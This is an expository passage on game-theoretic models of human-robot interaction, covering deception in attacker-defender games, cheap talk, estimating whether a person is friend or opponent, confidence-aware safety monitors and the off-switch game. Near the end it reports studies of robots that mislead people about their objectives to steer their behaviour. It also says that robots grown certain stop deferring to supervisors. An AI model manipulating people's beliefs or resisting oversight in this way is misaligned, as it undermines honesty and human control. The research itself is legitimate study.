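*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends this kind of game to one in which the state changes. An attacker knows a parameter θ, such as which computer on a network it wants to reach, and θ determines the payoffs. The defender knows only the prior over θ. The defender's payoff is the negative of the attacker's. They act simultaneously, then both see the two actions and the new state. The coordinator that turns an assistance game into a single-agent problem does not work here, because two opponents would not both follow its instructions.

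Let b be the belief about θ that follows from what both players have seen, and let π_A be the attacker's policy for the current step. After the attacker takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = π_A(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_A(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′).

The value of the game then satisfies

v(s, b) = max over π_A of min over π_D of E[ R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ · v(s′, b′) ],

where π_D is the defender's policy for this step, d is its action and R is the attacker's reward. Solving this recursion gives the value and the attacker's policy. For each state, v is a concave function of b, so an action that reveals something about θ cannot raise the attacker's future payoff on average. The attacker has to weigh that loss against what the action earns now.

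The recursion does not give the defender a policy. To calculate b′, the defender needs to know how probable the action was under each θ, and the attacker chooses these probabilities. Assuming that the attacker follows the equilibrium policy is not enough, as the two-play version of Aumann and Maschler's game shows. In equilibrium, the person tosses a coin on the first play, so the robot's belief stays at 1/2 and left and right look equally good on the second. If the robot therefore tosses a coin both times, a person in state 1 can pick top twice and expect 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is more than the equilibrium total of 3/4.

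The robot can prevent this without estimating the state. For each state, it sets an allowance of 3/4, the maximum total loss it will accept if that state is the true one. It tosses a coin on the first play, then calculates how much it would have lost on average in each state, given the person's move.

| Person's first move | Expected loss so far (state 1, state 2) | Allowance left (state 1, state 2) | Robot's chance of picking left next |
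|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 0, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4 |

The robot's greatest possible expected loss on the second play is the probability that it picks left if the state is 1, or right if the state is 2. The probabilities in the last column therefore match each allowance exactly, and the person cannot expect more than 3/4 in either state, whatever policy they follow.

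The dual game, which Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work by De Meyer and Rosenberg, turns this bookkeeping into a general method. In the dual game, the attacker chooses θ for itself and receives an extra payment ζ(θ), which can be negative. The vector ζ has one entry for each θ and takes the place of the belief. Its value satisfies

w(s, ζ) = min over π_D, ξ of max over a, θ of E[ ζ(θ) + R(s, a, d, s′; θ) + γ · ( w(s′, ξ) − ξ(θ) ) ].

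Here ξ is the defender's next vector, which it chooses separately for each possible attacker action and next state. In the example, both entries of ζ start at −3/4, the allowance with its sign reversed. If the person picks top, the entries become −1/4 and −3/4. The defender updates the vector from the action it sees and the new state, so it never needs to know the attacker's policy. It uses the prior only to choose the starting vector.

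Beliefs and payment vectors both vary continuously, so a computer cannot solve either recursion exactly by repeated calculation. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm stores the values at a limited number of points and improves each value by solving a linear program, a standard optimisation problem with fast solution methods.

They tested it on simulated computer networks of 6 to 10 nodes. Each node was a condition, such as access to a certain machine, and each link was an exploit that led from one condition to another. At every step, the attacker chose exploits to try and the defender chose exploits to block. An unblocked exploit succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The attacker had one of ten possible intents. The largest networks had 64 states and 676 possible actions for each player. The researchers ran 20 random networks of each size, each for as many steps as it had nodes.

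The baseline defender had learned the intent behind earlier attacks and played the equilibrium for that intent throughout. The attacker's real intent was generally different, and the attacker earned less on average against the new method than against this baseline. This is a weak test of defence against deception, because the baseline generally started with the wrong intent and could not revise it. A stronger baseline would have updated its belief during the attack while assuming that the attacker never disguised its intent.

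Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that the attacker must eventually pursue its real target. They quote Rosenberg and Vieille's principle that the informed player "cannot exploit its private information without revealing it, at least to some extent."

### A thief who feints

An example in the same paper provides the missing comparison. On each of two nights, a thief visits a museum or a gallery, and a guard goes to one of them. A visit to the museum is worth θ to the thief and a visit to the gallery is worth 1 − θ, but either is worth half as much if the guard is there. The guard has records of thefts with θ = 1/3, but this thief has θ = 2/3 and prefers the museum. A guard who trusts the records goes to the gallery both nights, and the thief gets 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. Zhang and colleagues compare this guard with one who tosses a coin to choose where to go on the first night, sees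 the thief at the museum and goes there on the second. The thief then gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 on average.

This calculation assumes that the thief goes to the museum on the first night. A thief who expects the guard to follow could exploit the guard's adaptive policy with a feint. The thief would visit the gallery first, for an average of 1/4, and then find the museum unguarded, for a total of 11/12.

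Suppose the guard knows only that θ is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. In equilibrium, the thief chooses at random on the first night, which reveals nothing, and goes to the preferred building on the second. The guard tosses a coin on the first night and on the second goes, with probability 7/8, to the building the thief visited on the first. The table gives the thief's total for three policies on the second night.

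| Guard's second night | Thief visits the preferred building twice | Thief feints first |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes where the thief went | 5/6 | 11/12 |
| Goes there with probability 7/8 | 7/8 | 7/8 |
| Tosses a coin again | 1 | 3/4 |

If the guard could not see where the thief had gone, the thief's payoff would be 1. Watching appears to be worth 1/6 to the guard if the thief does not feint, and it is still worth 1/8 in equilibrium. The guard keeps three-quarters of the benefit, even though the thief's first move carries no information, because the thief can hide the goal only by spending half of all first nights in the less valuable building.

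Compared with always following, the equilibrium policy leaves the guard 1/24 worse off against a straightforward thief and 1/24 better off against one who feints. Always following is therefore better if fewer than half of thieves feint.

### Where to send the scouts

The thief can mislead the guard because the guard sees only the thief's actions. In Palafox and colleagues' scouting model, the defender can sometimes observe the attacker's type directly. A tower may face an attack from the north, east or west. The attacker's type is the direction it prefers, and the defender initially considers all three equally likely. Before the attack, the defender divides its scouts among the directions. If the attacker prefers direction i, the scouts give a warning with probability r_i, the share of scouts watching that direction. They never raise a false alarm. The attacker knows how the scouts are divided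 and whether they have given a warning.

Each side then divides one unit of force among the directions. The attacker's force is tripled in its preferred direction and doubled in the others. In each direction, the attacker's payoff is roughly the square of the amount by which its multiplied force exceeds the defender's force, or zero if the defender's force is greater.

After a warning, the defender puts everything in the preferred direction and loses about (3 − 1)² = 4 from the attack. The next table shows the average outcome when the scouts report nothing, and then the average overall.

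| Scouts | Chance of a warning | Belief after silence (north, east, west) | Cost after silence | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.11 | 7.11 |
| One third in each direction | 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.11 | 6.07 |
| All in the north | 1/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 6.25 | 5.50 |

The defender gets a warning equally often whether it spreads the scouts evenly or sends them all north. When no warning comes, evenly spread scouts leave its belief about the direction of attack unchanged, but if all the scouts are in the north, the defender can rule out that direction and divide its force between the other two.

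Palafox and colleagues found the same pattern by computation. Expected cost varied surprisingly little with the allocation, and the best allocations removed all doubt about one direction instead of some doubt about each. In the table, the best allocation lowers the cost by only 9 per cent compared with an even one. The result also depends on the symmetry. When the researchers raised one preferred direction's multiplier from 3 to 5, the defender without a warning put more force there, even in some cases where an attack from there had become unlikely.

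Whether the attacker knows about the scouts makes no difference in the symmetric game. Even when the defender has a warning, the attacker's surplus is 3 − 1 = 2 in its preferred direction and 2 − 0 = 2 in an undefended one, so it gains nothing by switching. If the preferred multiplier were only 2.5, the attacker would do better to attack elsewhere whenever the defender put everything in the preferred direction, so the defender would have to hold some force back even after a warning.

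The assumption that there are no false alarms is more important, because it means the attacker cannot imitate another type. If the scouts could see only troop movements, the attacker could march some troops the wrong way, and the defender would face the same problem as the museum guard. Palafox and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

### Studying an opponent who does not suspect it

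A robot can also move so that an opponent's response is easier to interpret. In *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games*, Hu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) study a leader who wants to estimate a hidden number M that governs how a follower moves. If the leader is at position x, the follower tries to be at M·x while limiting its effort. A leader at zero learns nothing about M, because M·0 is zero for every M. The farther the leader moves from zero, the more the follower's response varies with M.

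The game has three steps.

1. The leader chooses how to move, balancing two aims. It wants to stay close to a planned route, and it also wants the follower's response to be informative.
2. The follower sees the leader's whole path and then tracks it, scaled by M.
3. The leader observes the follower's path and picks the value of M that makes this path most probable.

Hu and colleagues measure informativeness by Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probability of the observed path changes with M. The standard error of the leader's estimate is at least one divided by the square root of the Fisher information. In this model, doubling the leader's distance from zero along the whole path quadruples the Fisher information and so halves this lower bound.

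The simulations varied the weight on the planned route relative to the weight on information. The true M was 1. The last column follows from the published Fisher information.

| Route weight ÷ information weight | Fisher information | Smallest possible standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.146 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 0.004 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 32 |

Departing from the route greatly improves the estimate, but one run still gives far too little information to measure an M of 1. The paper therefore also covers the case where the leader combines estimates from repeated runs. Thirty runs as informative as the one in the top row could reduce the standard error to about 0.5.

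The follower knows that the leader is there but not what the leader is trying to learn. Like the hider in the hide-and-seek experiments, it reacts to the other player's movements without considering their purpose. It randomises its control to obscure its intentions, but in the model only the average of that control affects its movement, so its path is equally revealing however much it randomises.

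A follower who understood the probe could behave as if M had another value. If every follower tracked the path with the same false M, the leader would learn nothing. Hu and colleagues leave such deliberate distortion to future work, so their results show the probe's value only against an unsuspecting follower.

Some of that value could survive, because a bold probe also increases what the follower loses by lying. Suppose M is either 1 or 2, and the follower loses the square of its distance from where it wants to be. Pretending to have the other M loses it 1 if the leader is at x = 1 and 9 if the leader is at x = 3. If keeping M secret is worth 4 to the follower, pretending may be worthwhile at x = 1 but not at x = 3. The same calculation applies to moving the doors farther apart in the two-door game. The leader would then choose its path partly so that the follower does best by being truthful,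 an aim that Fisher information alone does not represent.

### Routes that keep two goals possible

Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika (2026), in *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game*, compute what happens when both sides anticipate what their moves reveal. A traveller crosses a network of roads to reach one of two goals. After each move, an opponent can make some roads more costly, for example by blocking them. The traveller wants to minimise the total cost of the journey, which the opponent wants to maximise. The researchers' algorithm starts with one default policy for each side and repeatedly adds each side's best reply to the current solution, until neither side could gain more than a small preset amount by changing its policy.

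In one case, only the traveller has a secret. The first goal has a prior probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. Each goal has its own best route when the opponent knows the destination. In equilibrium, a traveller heading for the first goal sets out along the first route 89 per cent of the time, and one heading for the second goal does so 81 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing the traveller take the first route therefore raises the opponent's belief in the first goal only from 0.60 to 0.62. Seeing the traveller take the second route lowers it to 0.46.

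The disguise works until the paths to the two goals separate, when the opponent becomes certain of the traveller's goal. By then the opponent has already had to choose which roads to attack, and has chosen at random to guard against both possibilities. The traveller's expected cost is 14.51, which is 26 per cent lower than the 19.6 expected when the opponent knows the goal from the start. An opponent who judged the goal from the first route alone, without allowing for imitation, would be wrong nearly four times in ten.

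In another case, the opponent hides which roads it can attack. It is one of two types, and the traveller initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the more common one. Both types make the same first change to the roads, so the traveller's belief stays at 0.8. The rarer type could do more damage immediately with a different change, but that would reveal its type. Some earlier work on deception aims to make an observer as uncertain as possible, which here would mean a belief of 0.5. Rostobaya and colleagues point out that this may not be best when deception is only a means to another objective. Rewarding a probing robot for reducing entropy is a similar mistake, because reducing uncertainty is also only a means to another objective.

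In another version of the game, both players have secrets. The next table gives the traveller's expected cost, averaged over the opponent's two types, so the figures differ from the earlier ones.

| | Traveller knows which roads are at risk | Traveller does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent knows the goal** | 18.76 | 20.30 |
| **Opponent does not know the goal** | 14.70 | 18.41 |

Hiding the goal saves the traveller 4.06 if it knows which roads are at risk, but only 1.89 if it does not. Routes that conceal the goal do not always avoid the worst attacks. A traveller heading for the first goal now takes a safer route 44 per cent of the time, which reveals its destination because no one heading for the second goal would take that route. These results come from one small network with two goals, and a different map could change the size of the effects or even which player gains overall.

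Krusniak and colleagues use drone pursuit games as a more physical test. An active drone plans for what it may see later, whereas a passive one plans only from what it has already seen. The table gives the pursuer's average distance from the evader, so lower is better for the pursuer.

| Game | Evader | Passive pursuer | Active pursuer | Pursuer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open area | Passive | 12.58 | 9.97 | 2.61 |
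| Open area | Active | 13.97 | 12.98 | 0.99 |
| Area with obstacles | Passive | 19.62 | 17.93 | 1.69 |
| Area with obstacles | Active | 18.91 | 16.75 | 2.16 |

In the open area, the pursuer's benefit from planning to look around fell by more than half when the evader also planned to look around. With obstacles, the benefit rose slightly, perhaps because the active evader planned badly there. It did worse than the passive evader against both pursuers. Krusniak and colleagues suggest that hiding well in that game needs a longer memory than their planner had. Neither change is reliable, because each average comes from only 20 games and has a standard error between 1.2 and 1.9.

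The drones also could not randomise, which is the main way of hiding in Aumann and Maschler's game. An evader that always makes the same choice in the same situation is easier to predict than one that sometimes chooses at random, so a pursuer may learn less from a capable opponent than these games suggest. All the players in these studies were programs, so the results don't show how often people feint. The museum guard would need to know that before deciding whether to follow every time.

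## Partly shared interests and an unknown relationship

The museum guard knew that the visitor was a thief, but a robot often knows less about the person it is dealing with. The person's goals may almost match the robot's, or the robot may not know whether the person is a friend or an opponent. The robot then has to decide how much to trust what the person says and does.

### What an answer is worth when interests differ

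In the two-door game, the person has to take a detour to disguise their goal, but a false answer to a question may carry no penalty. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much one side can learn from the other's answers when lying carries no penalty and the two sides' interests partly differ.

For example, a rehabilitation robot might ask a patient how weak their arm is today. The weakness θ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the patient knows it. The robot chooses an amount of help y and loses (y − θ)², so its best choice is y = θ, which still leaves the patient some work to do. The patient loses (y − θ − b)², where b is a small positive bias known to both, and so prefers a little more help.

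When b is 1/20, patients would add 0.05 to their answers if the robot took those answers literally. If the robot then subtracted 0.05, patients would add 0.10, and so on. Precise answers therefore cannot be an equilibrium. An equilibrium is possible with vague answers, because they make the patient choose between amounts of help that are far apart. The most informative equilibrium has three answers.

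| Answer | Weakness θ | Help supplied |
|---|---|---|
| "Slightly weak" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fairly weak" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Very weak" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A patient whose weakness is exactly 0.133 would like 0.183 of help, which is midway between 0.067 and 0.300, so the first two answers suit this patient equally well. Applying the same condition at the other cut shows that each interval must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. A fourth interval would not fit between 0 and 1, because even if the first had no width, the other three would have a total width of 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

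Without an answer, the robot supplies 0.5 and loses 1/12 on average. The next table shows how much of that loss remains after the most informative answer.

| Bias b | Number of different answers | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 4% |
| 1/20 | 3 | 19% |
| 1/10 | 2 | 37% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 73% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 100% |

At b = 1/4, the patient and the robot still agree that a weaker arm needs more help, but the robot learns nothing by asking. This also hurts the patient, whose average loss in each of these equilibria is the robot's plus b². Patients would therefore gain on average from a test that accurately measured their strength. The table shows only the best case, since there is always another equilibrium in which the robot ignores every answer.

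### A friend or an opponent

The rehabilitation robot knows how the patient's interests differ from its own, but a robot at the two doors may not know whether the person wants it to succeed. Suppose the robot has to be at the door the person wants to use, either to hold it open for a guest or to stop a thief. With probability q the person is a friend, who walks straight to the wanted door and gains 1 if the robot chooses that door. Otherwise the person is an opponent, who loses 1 if the robot chooses the wanted door. Walking towards the unwanted door reduces the person's payoff by 0.2.

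If q is above 1/2, the robot follows every walk. Opponents therefore always walk the wrong way, and the robot is right only about friends. Watching raises its chance of being right from 1/2 to q, a gain of 0.3 when q = 0.8.

If q is below 1/2, the robot cannot always follow, because it would be wrong more often than right. In equilibrium, opponents walk straight just often enough to make the walk uninformative, so the robot gains nothing from watching. With q = 0.4, opponents walk straight one time in six, so half of all walks are straight (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5). The robot follows 60 per cent of the time, which makes opponents indifferent between the two walks. Friends are worse off because of opponents, since the robot goes to a friend's door only 60 per cent of the time.

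A robot that can recognise friends, perhaps by a badge, does better. The next table assumes that opponents know about the badges.

| Share of friends, q | How often the robot is right by watching | How often it is right by watching and checking badges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 70% |

At q = 0.4, neither the walk nor the badge alone helps the robot choose a door, but together they are worth 0.2. Learning about the relationship is valuable here because it helps the robot decide when to rely on other evidence. A robot that misjudges the relationship, believing q is 0.8 when it is really 0.4, will follow everybody, and if opponents realise this, it will be right only 40 per cent of the time.

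The robot could also learn from experience, by noting which door each person finally uses. At q = 0.8, one meeting reveals an opponent who walks the wrong way. But an opponent who expects a second meeting may behave differently at the first. If both meetings matter equally, the opponent still does better by using the disguise at the first meeting. They lose 0.2 there and 0.6 at the second meeting, where the robot knows it faces an opponent, for a total of 0.8. If they walk straight at the first meeting and use the disguise at the second, they lose 1 and then 0.2, for a total of 1.2.

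If the second meeting matters three times as much, an opponent's total is 1.8 for disguising at once and still 1.2 for walking straight first. All opponents therefore behave like friends at the first meeting, and the robot learns nothing about the relationship until the second. So good behaviour when little is at stake is weak evidence of friendship if the person expects the stakes to rise.

### Estimating the relationship from behaviour

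Psychologists measure how much people care about others' payoffs with a quantity called social value orientation. One version expresses it as an angle φ, and the person maximises

cos φ · (own payoff) + sin φ · (the other's payoff).

At 0° the person is selfish, at 45° they give both payoffs equal weight, and at 90° they care only about the other's payoff. With a negative angle, they gain from the other's losses. In 2019 Wilko Schwarting and colleagues used this angle in a planner for self-driving cars. The planner estimates each driver's angle from how they move, then solves a game between the cars to predict what happens next. The team reported that including the angle reduced prediction error on recorded human driving by about 25 per cent.

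Only some situations reveal a driver's angle. At the crossing, each car gets 2 if both yield. If only one goes, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, and if they crash, each loses 10. Any driver between −38° and 63° does best by doing the opposite of the robot, so the robot cannot tell a selfish driver from an even-handed one. A motorway merge might distinguish them. If the driver loses 1 point by making room and the robot gains 3, drivers above about 18° make room and the rest do not. The merge is like a critical decision point, except that it distinguishes between possible relationships instead of possible goals.

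In the crossing example, the formula also implies that a driver with an angle below −38° would go even if that meant a crash, because the robot's loss would matter more to them than their own. Few competitive drivers are like that, so a single angle may describe mild rivalry in traffic better than strong hostility.

Another approach is to estimate the person's payoffs directly. In a simple case, a robot pushes a handle toward a target, and a person pushes the handle too. The person minimises w·e² + h², where e is the remaining error, h is the person's own push and w may be positive or negative, so the person pushes h = w·e. The robot's prior for w is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a friend (positive w) and an opponent (negative w) are equally likely.

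Suppose 4 cm remain after both have pushed, and the robot measures the person's push as 2 cm, with a standard error of 1 cm. The measurement alone gives an estimate for w of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.25. Combining it with the starting distribution gives a mean of 0.47 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The probability that the person is an opponent falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent. This calculation assumes that the person is not pushing helpfully just to win the robot's trust.

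Bianchin and colleagues represent each player's costs as weighted sums of known functions and estimate many weights at once. The condition that a player is acting optimally then becomes a linear equation in the unknown weights, and every new measurement adds another equation. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, a few matrix operations update the whole belief about the weights, and the program can then discard the measurement.

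In one simulation, one player estimated the other's costs from 30 measurements made a hundredth of a second apart. Average predictions from these estimates closely followed the other player's real inputs. A band was also drawn around 10,000 possible futures simulated over six seconds. With 99 per cent confidence, another future drawn from the same belief would leave the band at most 5.31 per cent of the time.

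This guarantee covers futures generated from the robot's own belief, not the real player's behaviour. If the model of the player is wrong, the real movement can leave the band much more often. The test also favoured the method, because the true costs were drawn from the same distribution as the starting belief. In a second, nonlinear simulation, the estimates were accurate for states the system had visited and remained uncertain elsewhere. The method allows only non-negative costs, so it could not detect an opponent like the one in the handle example.

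### When both sides are learning

While the robot is estimating the person's aims, the person may be estimating the robot's. Many methods instead assume that the person already knows the robot's aims. The handle example shows how this assumption distorts the robot's estimate.

The handle is again 12 cm from the target, and the person gives equal weight to the error and their own effort. The robot puts a weight of 4 on the error, but the person believes this weight is 1, so they expect to share the work and push 4 cm. If the robot assumes the person knows its weight, it expects a push of only 2 cm. When the person pushes 4 cm instead, the robot attributes the difference to their aims and concludes that they weight the error at 2.5 instead of 1. It then plans to push 6.4 cm next time instead of 8 cm. If the person has meanwhile learned the robot's true weight and pushes only 2 cm, the handle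 will stop 3.6 cm short of the target instead of 2 cm.

A robot that knows what the person believes avoids this mistake. If the person expects the robot's weight to be 1 and pushes 4 cm, the robot can infer that the person's own weight must be 1. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2026) introduces N-PACE, a method based on this idea. At every step, each player does three things.

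1. It chooses an action using its own true aims and its current estimate of the other's aims.
2. It predicts the other's action using that estimate and a second estimate, of what the other currently believes about *it*.
3. It compares the prediction with what the other did and corrects the first estimate. It also works out what the other must have learned from its own action, and corrects the second.

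For a class of games in which each player's action depends linearly on its own aim, the estimates provably converge if the players learn slowly enough and their movements remain informative. Estimates that treat the other player as fully informed may fail to converge at any learning rate.

The bias can do harm even when the players want the same thing. In one simulation, two players had to land a spacecraft together. One controlled its angle and knew only the horizontal position of the landing site, while the other controlled the thrust and knew only the vertical position. When each assumed the other knew both positions, their estimates overshot and the craft landed in the wrong place. With N-PACE, it landed close to the target.

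Soltanian and Zhang also simulated 300 encounters between two cars at an intersection, each unsure how aggressive the other was. Both cars used the same method each time.

| Method | Collisions in 300 encounters | Average time to cross (s) | Average control effort (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars know everything | 0 | 1.497 | 5.00 |
| Each assumes the other knows its aims | 13 | 1.593 | 4.92 |
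| N-PACE | 4 | 1.599 | 4.86 |
| N-PACE with weak signalling | 1 | 1.521 | 5.42 |
| N-PACE with stronger signalling | 0 | 1.499 | 5.44 |
| Prepares for the worst aims | 2 | 1.651 | 6.23 |

A signalling car adds a penalty for every error in the other's estimate of how aggressive it is, so it moves in ways that make this clear. This removed the remaining collisions and made crossings faster, but took about 12 per cent more control effort. Soltanian and Zhang prove that such signalling never increases the other's estimation error at the next step. Signalling may still not benefit the driver who does it, since a driver who would gain by seeming more aggressive than they are has no reason to signal honestly.

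Each car in the last row assumes that the other car has the most dangerous level of aggressiveness in the known range. These cars crossed slowly and still crashed twice, because preparing for the other car's worst possible aims gives less protection than preparing for its worst possible actions.

N-PACE requires information about how the other side learns and what it believed at the start. In a simulated lane merge, Soltanian and Zhang gave the cars wrong starting beliefs about each other, with errors of up to 70 per cent, and the estimates still converged in all 50 runs. With larger errors, the estimates began to diverge. None of the drivers in these tests was human, and Soltanian and Zhang acknowledge that the way people learn may be unknown. The results therefore show that the bias exists, but not that a car could correct it when the other driver is a person.

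### Robots that exploit trust

A robot that tracks what a person believes about it can also try to change that belief. Losey and Sadigh studied a plate-carrying robot that did this by bringing one plate instead of two, which left a person who trusted it worse off.

In another of their simulations, a robot and a person moved a table to a goal. Both wanted it there and wanted to save effort, but the person at first thought the robot cared much less about effort than it did. A robot that planned for a trusting person began by pulling the table away from the goal. This convinced the person that the robot would not do much of the work, so they took over. Both did better than when the robot behaved as if the person already knew how much it cared about effort. Exploiting trust can therefore benefit both sides. But when the simulated person drew no conclusions from the robot's movements, the pull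 was wasted, and the robot could do worse than with an honest strategy.

Losey and Sadigh then asked ten volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped. The other sometimes pushed the pendulum off balance at the start, because its payoff also rewarded it for involving the person. With the second version, people worked for more of the time and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time, and both differences were statistically significant. People felt that they understood the two versions about equally well.

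The researchers concluded that people wrongly believed the second robot did not want the pendulum upright. The survey is less clear, because it combined that statement with the statement that the robot's objective differed from the participant's. The participants may have been partly right, since the second robot's objective did differ in that it included having the person do more of the work.

Losey and Sadigh suggest using such strategies in rehabilitation, where too much help can harm a patient's recovery. Such a robot faces the same conflict as the one that asked about the patient's arm, because the patient wants more help than is good for them. Here, though, the robot exaggerates its reluctance to help, whereas in the earlier case the patient exaggerated their weakness. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on the patient's consent, which the payoff functions do not represent. The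 effect may also fade, as it did in the experiment by Sagheb and colleagues when drivers learned to get past the robot car.

### Opponents who train the robot

Opposition can help a robot too. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (2019), Duan, Wang and colleagues had people try to snatch objects from a simulated robot arm while it was learning to grasp. The person saw each successful grasp and chose one of six directions to pull. The robot scored 0 for a failed grasp, 1 for a grasp that survived the pull, and less than 1 for a grasp that did not. It used these scores to adjust its choice of grasps.

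Twenty-five participants, five for each object, each trained the robot for about ten minutes. Duan and colleagues compared the resulting grasping policies with those of a robot that had practised alone and one that had trained against a program that learned to snatch. They tested each policy 50 times, with a pull in a random direction after each grasp. The table gives the percentage of grasps that held, and the first column is averaged over participants.

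| Object | Trained against people | Trained against a program | Practised alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 40 | 38 | 4 |
| T-shape | 47 | 54 | 34 |
| Half-nut | 36 | 38 | 36 |
| Round nut | 46 | 50 | 40 |
| Stick | 67 | 54 | 18 |

The robot that practised alone could lift the bottle and the stick with a poor grip, so it had little reason to look for a better one. An opponent exposed those poor grips immediately. An opponent added little with the nuts, because their curved parts almost forced a good grip. Overall, training against people was significantly better than practising alone, but not significantly different from training against the program. Duan and colleagues had expected people to be better opponents than the program because people understand how objects move. People did aim their pulls well on the stick, but almost any pull would dislodge a badly held bottle.

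The experimenters told participants to make the robot fail but did not tell them that it was learning. A determined opponent who knew this might save the most effective pull for the test, as the informed player in Aumann and Maschler's game saves a secret for the last play. These participants cared only about winning each round, so the robot learned from them.

The experimenters had assigned participants to be the robot's opponents, but at least one changed that relationship during the session. This participant noticed that some pulls were hard for the robot and stopped using them, apparently to help it. A robot that treated every pull as a real attempt to win would have overestimated the strength of its grip.

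### Falling back on caution

Any of these estimates can be wrong, so a robot needs a way to act when it doubts its model of the person. One option is to move towards the policy that guarantees its security value.

An assertive choice can require high confidence in the robot's model of the person, as the crossing example shows. Suppose the model predicts that the person will yield with probability 0.95. If the model is right, going is worth 3.3 to the robot and yielding is worth 1.95. If the model is wrong and the person does the worst thing possible, going is worth −10 and yielding is worth 1. The robot should go only if it is at least 89 per cent sure that the model is right, on top of the 5 per cent chance of not yielding that the model already includes.

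*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* applies this reasoning to a safety monitor, a program that takes control from a car's planner when a collision is close. A standard monitor treats the encounter as a zero-sum game and intervenes wherever the worst possible driver could force a crash. This is safe but leads to unnecessary interventions, because few drivers try to crash.

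The new monitor keeps a joint belief about whether the driver is leading or following and how closely the driver fits the model. It ignores only the movements that are very improbable under this belief and protects against the worst of the rest. If the driver behaves unexpectedly, the belief shifts towards a poor fit, more movements become plausible, and the monitor again protects against nearly every movement. The next table shows how often the monitor took control in simulated encounters (the override rate).

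| Scenario and driver | Standard monitor | Confidence-aware monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Roundabout, fits the model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Roundabout, fits it with some noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Roundabout, distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |
| Highway, fits the model | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Highway, fits it with some noise | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Highway, distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 |

The robot had no collisions under either monitor. At the roundabout, the confidence-aware monitor raised the robot's total reward by about 28 per cent when the driver fitted the model and hardly changed it when the driver was distracted. Under a version that always treated the model as correct, the robot collided with a quarter of the distracted drivers. Another version tracked confidence but used a model in which people ignore the robot. It brought no benefit, because people who reacted to the robot never fitted that model.

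The researchers also replayed 200 recorded encounters between real cars. The new monitor would have intervened less often than the standard one, but it would still have overruled some manoeuvres that human drivers completed. Recorded drivers cannot react to the monitor, so this test measures excess caution better than safety.

A driver who wanted to exploit the monitor would be harder to handle, because they could behave as the model predicts until the monitor became less conservative, and then deviate. The tests included inattentive drivers but no deceptive ones.

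A designer can also fix the degree of caution in advance. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* describes a robot that starts from a prediction of the person's movements and plans for the worst deviation within a set margin. With a margin of zero, the robot relies entirely on the prediction, and as the margin grows, its planning approaches the worst case. In simulations with one to ten people, a wider margin led to fewer collisions but longer journeys.

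The same paper reports a test in which 24 people assembled toy towers while a drone circled the room. The drone came within half a metre of someone significantly less often with the paper's method than with a rival planner. It completed about as many laps, and people rated it safer and more attentive. The test compared two planners rather than two levels of caution, so only the simulations measure what is lost by keeping a wider margin.

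### Handing the decision to a person

A robot that is unsure whether to act can ask a person to decide, if there is time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this choice in 2017 as the off-switch game, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person choose between the two. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2 to both of them, switching off is worth 0, and only the person knows the action's value. Acting is worth 0.5 on average. If the person chooses correctly with probability p, deferring is worth 2.5p − 1 on average, so the robot should defer if p is above 0.6. A robot that is certain the action is worth 3 gains nothing by deferring, however good the person's judgement.

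Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extend this game to two machines that are unsure which game they are playing. In one of their examples, two robots and their supervisor all want the same result. The payoffs can be read as describing two jobs, A and B, to be divided between the robots. Everyone gets 4 if the robots take the right jobs, 1 if they swap them, 3 if both do A and 2 if both do B. The supervisor knows which robot should do which job, but the robots do not.

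If the two possibilities are equally likely, the robots can secure 3 by both doing A. If they let the supervisor decide for both, they get 4 when the supervisor chooses well and 1 otherwise. The average is 1 + 3p, where p is the probability that the supervisor chooses well. Deferring is therefore better when p is above 2/3, and is then the only equilibrium. If the robots become sure which arrangement is right, they stop deferring to any supervisor who might make a mistake.

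The results are harder to predict when the robots may have conflicting interests. Dable-Heath and colleagues calculate the equilibria for two robots that are unsure whether each one's best action depends on what the other does, as in rock-paper-scissors. In some cases, a robot becomes more willing to accept supervision as the supervisor becomes less reliable. Designers therefore cannot assume that a better supervisor always makes robots more willing to defer. In the analysis, the supervisor follows a fixed rule, and there are no experiments with people.

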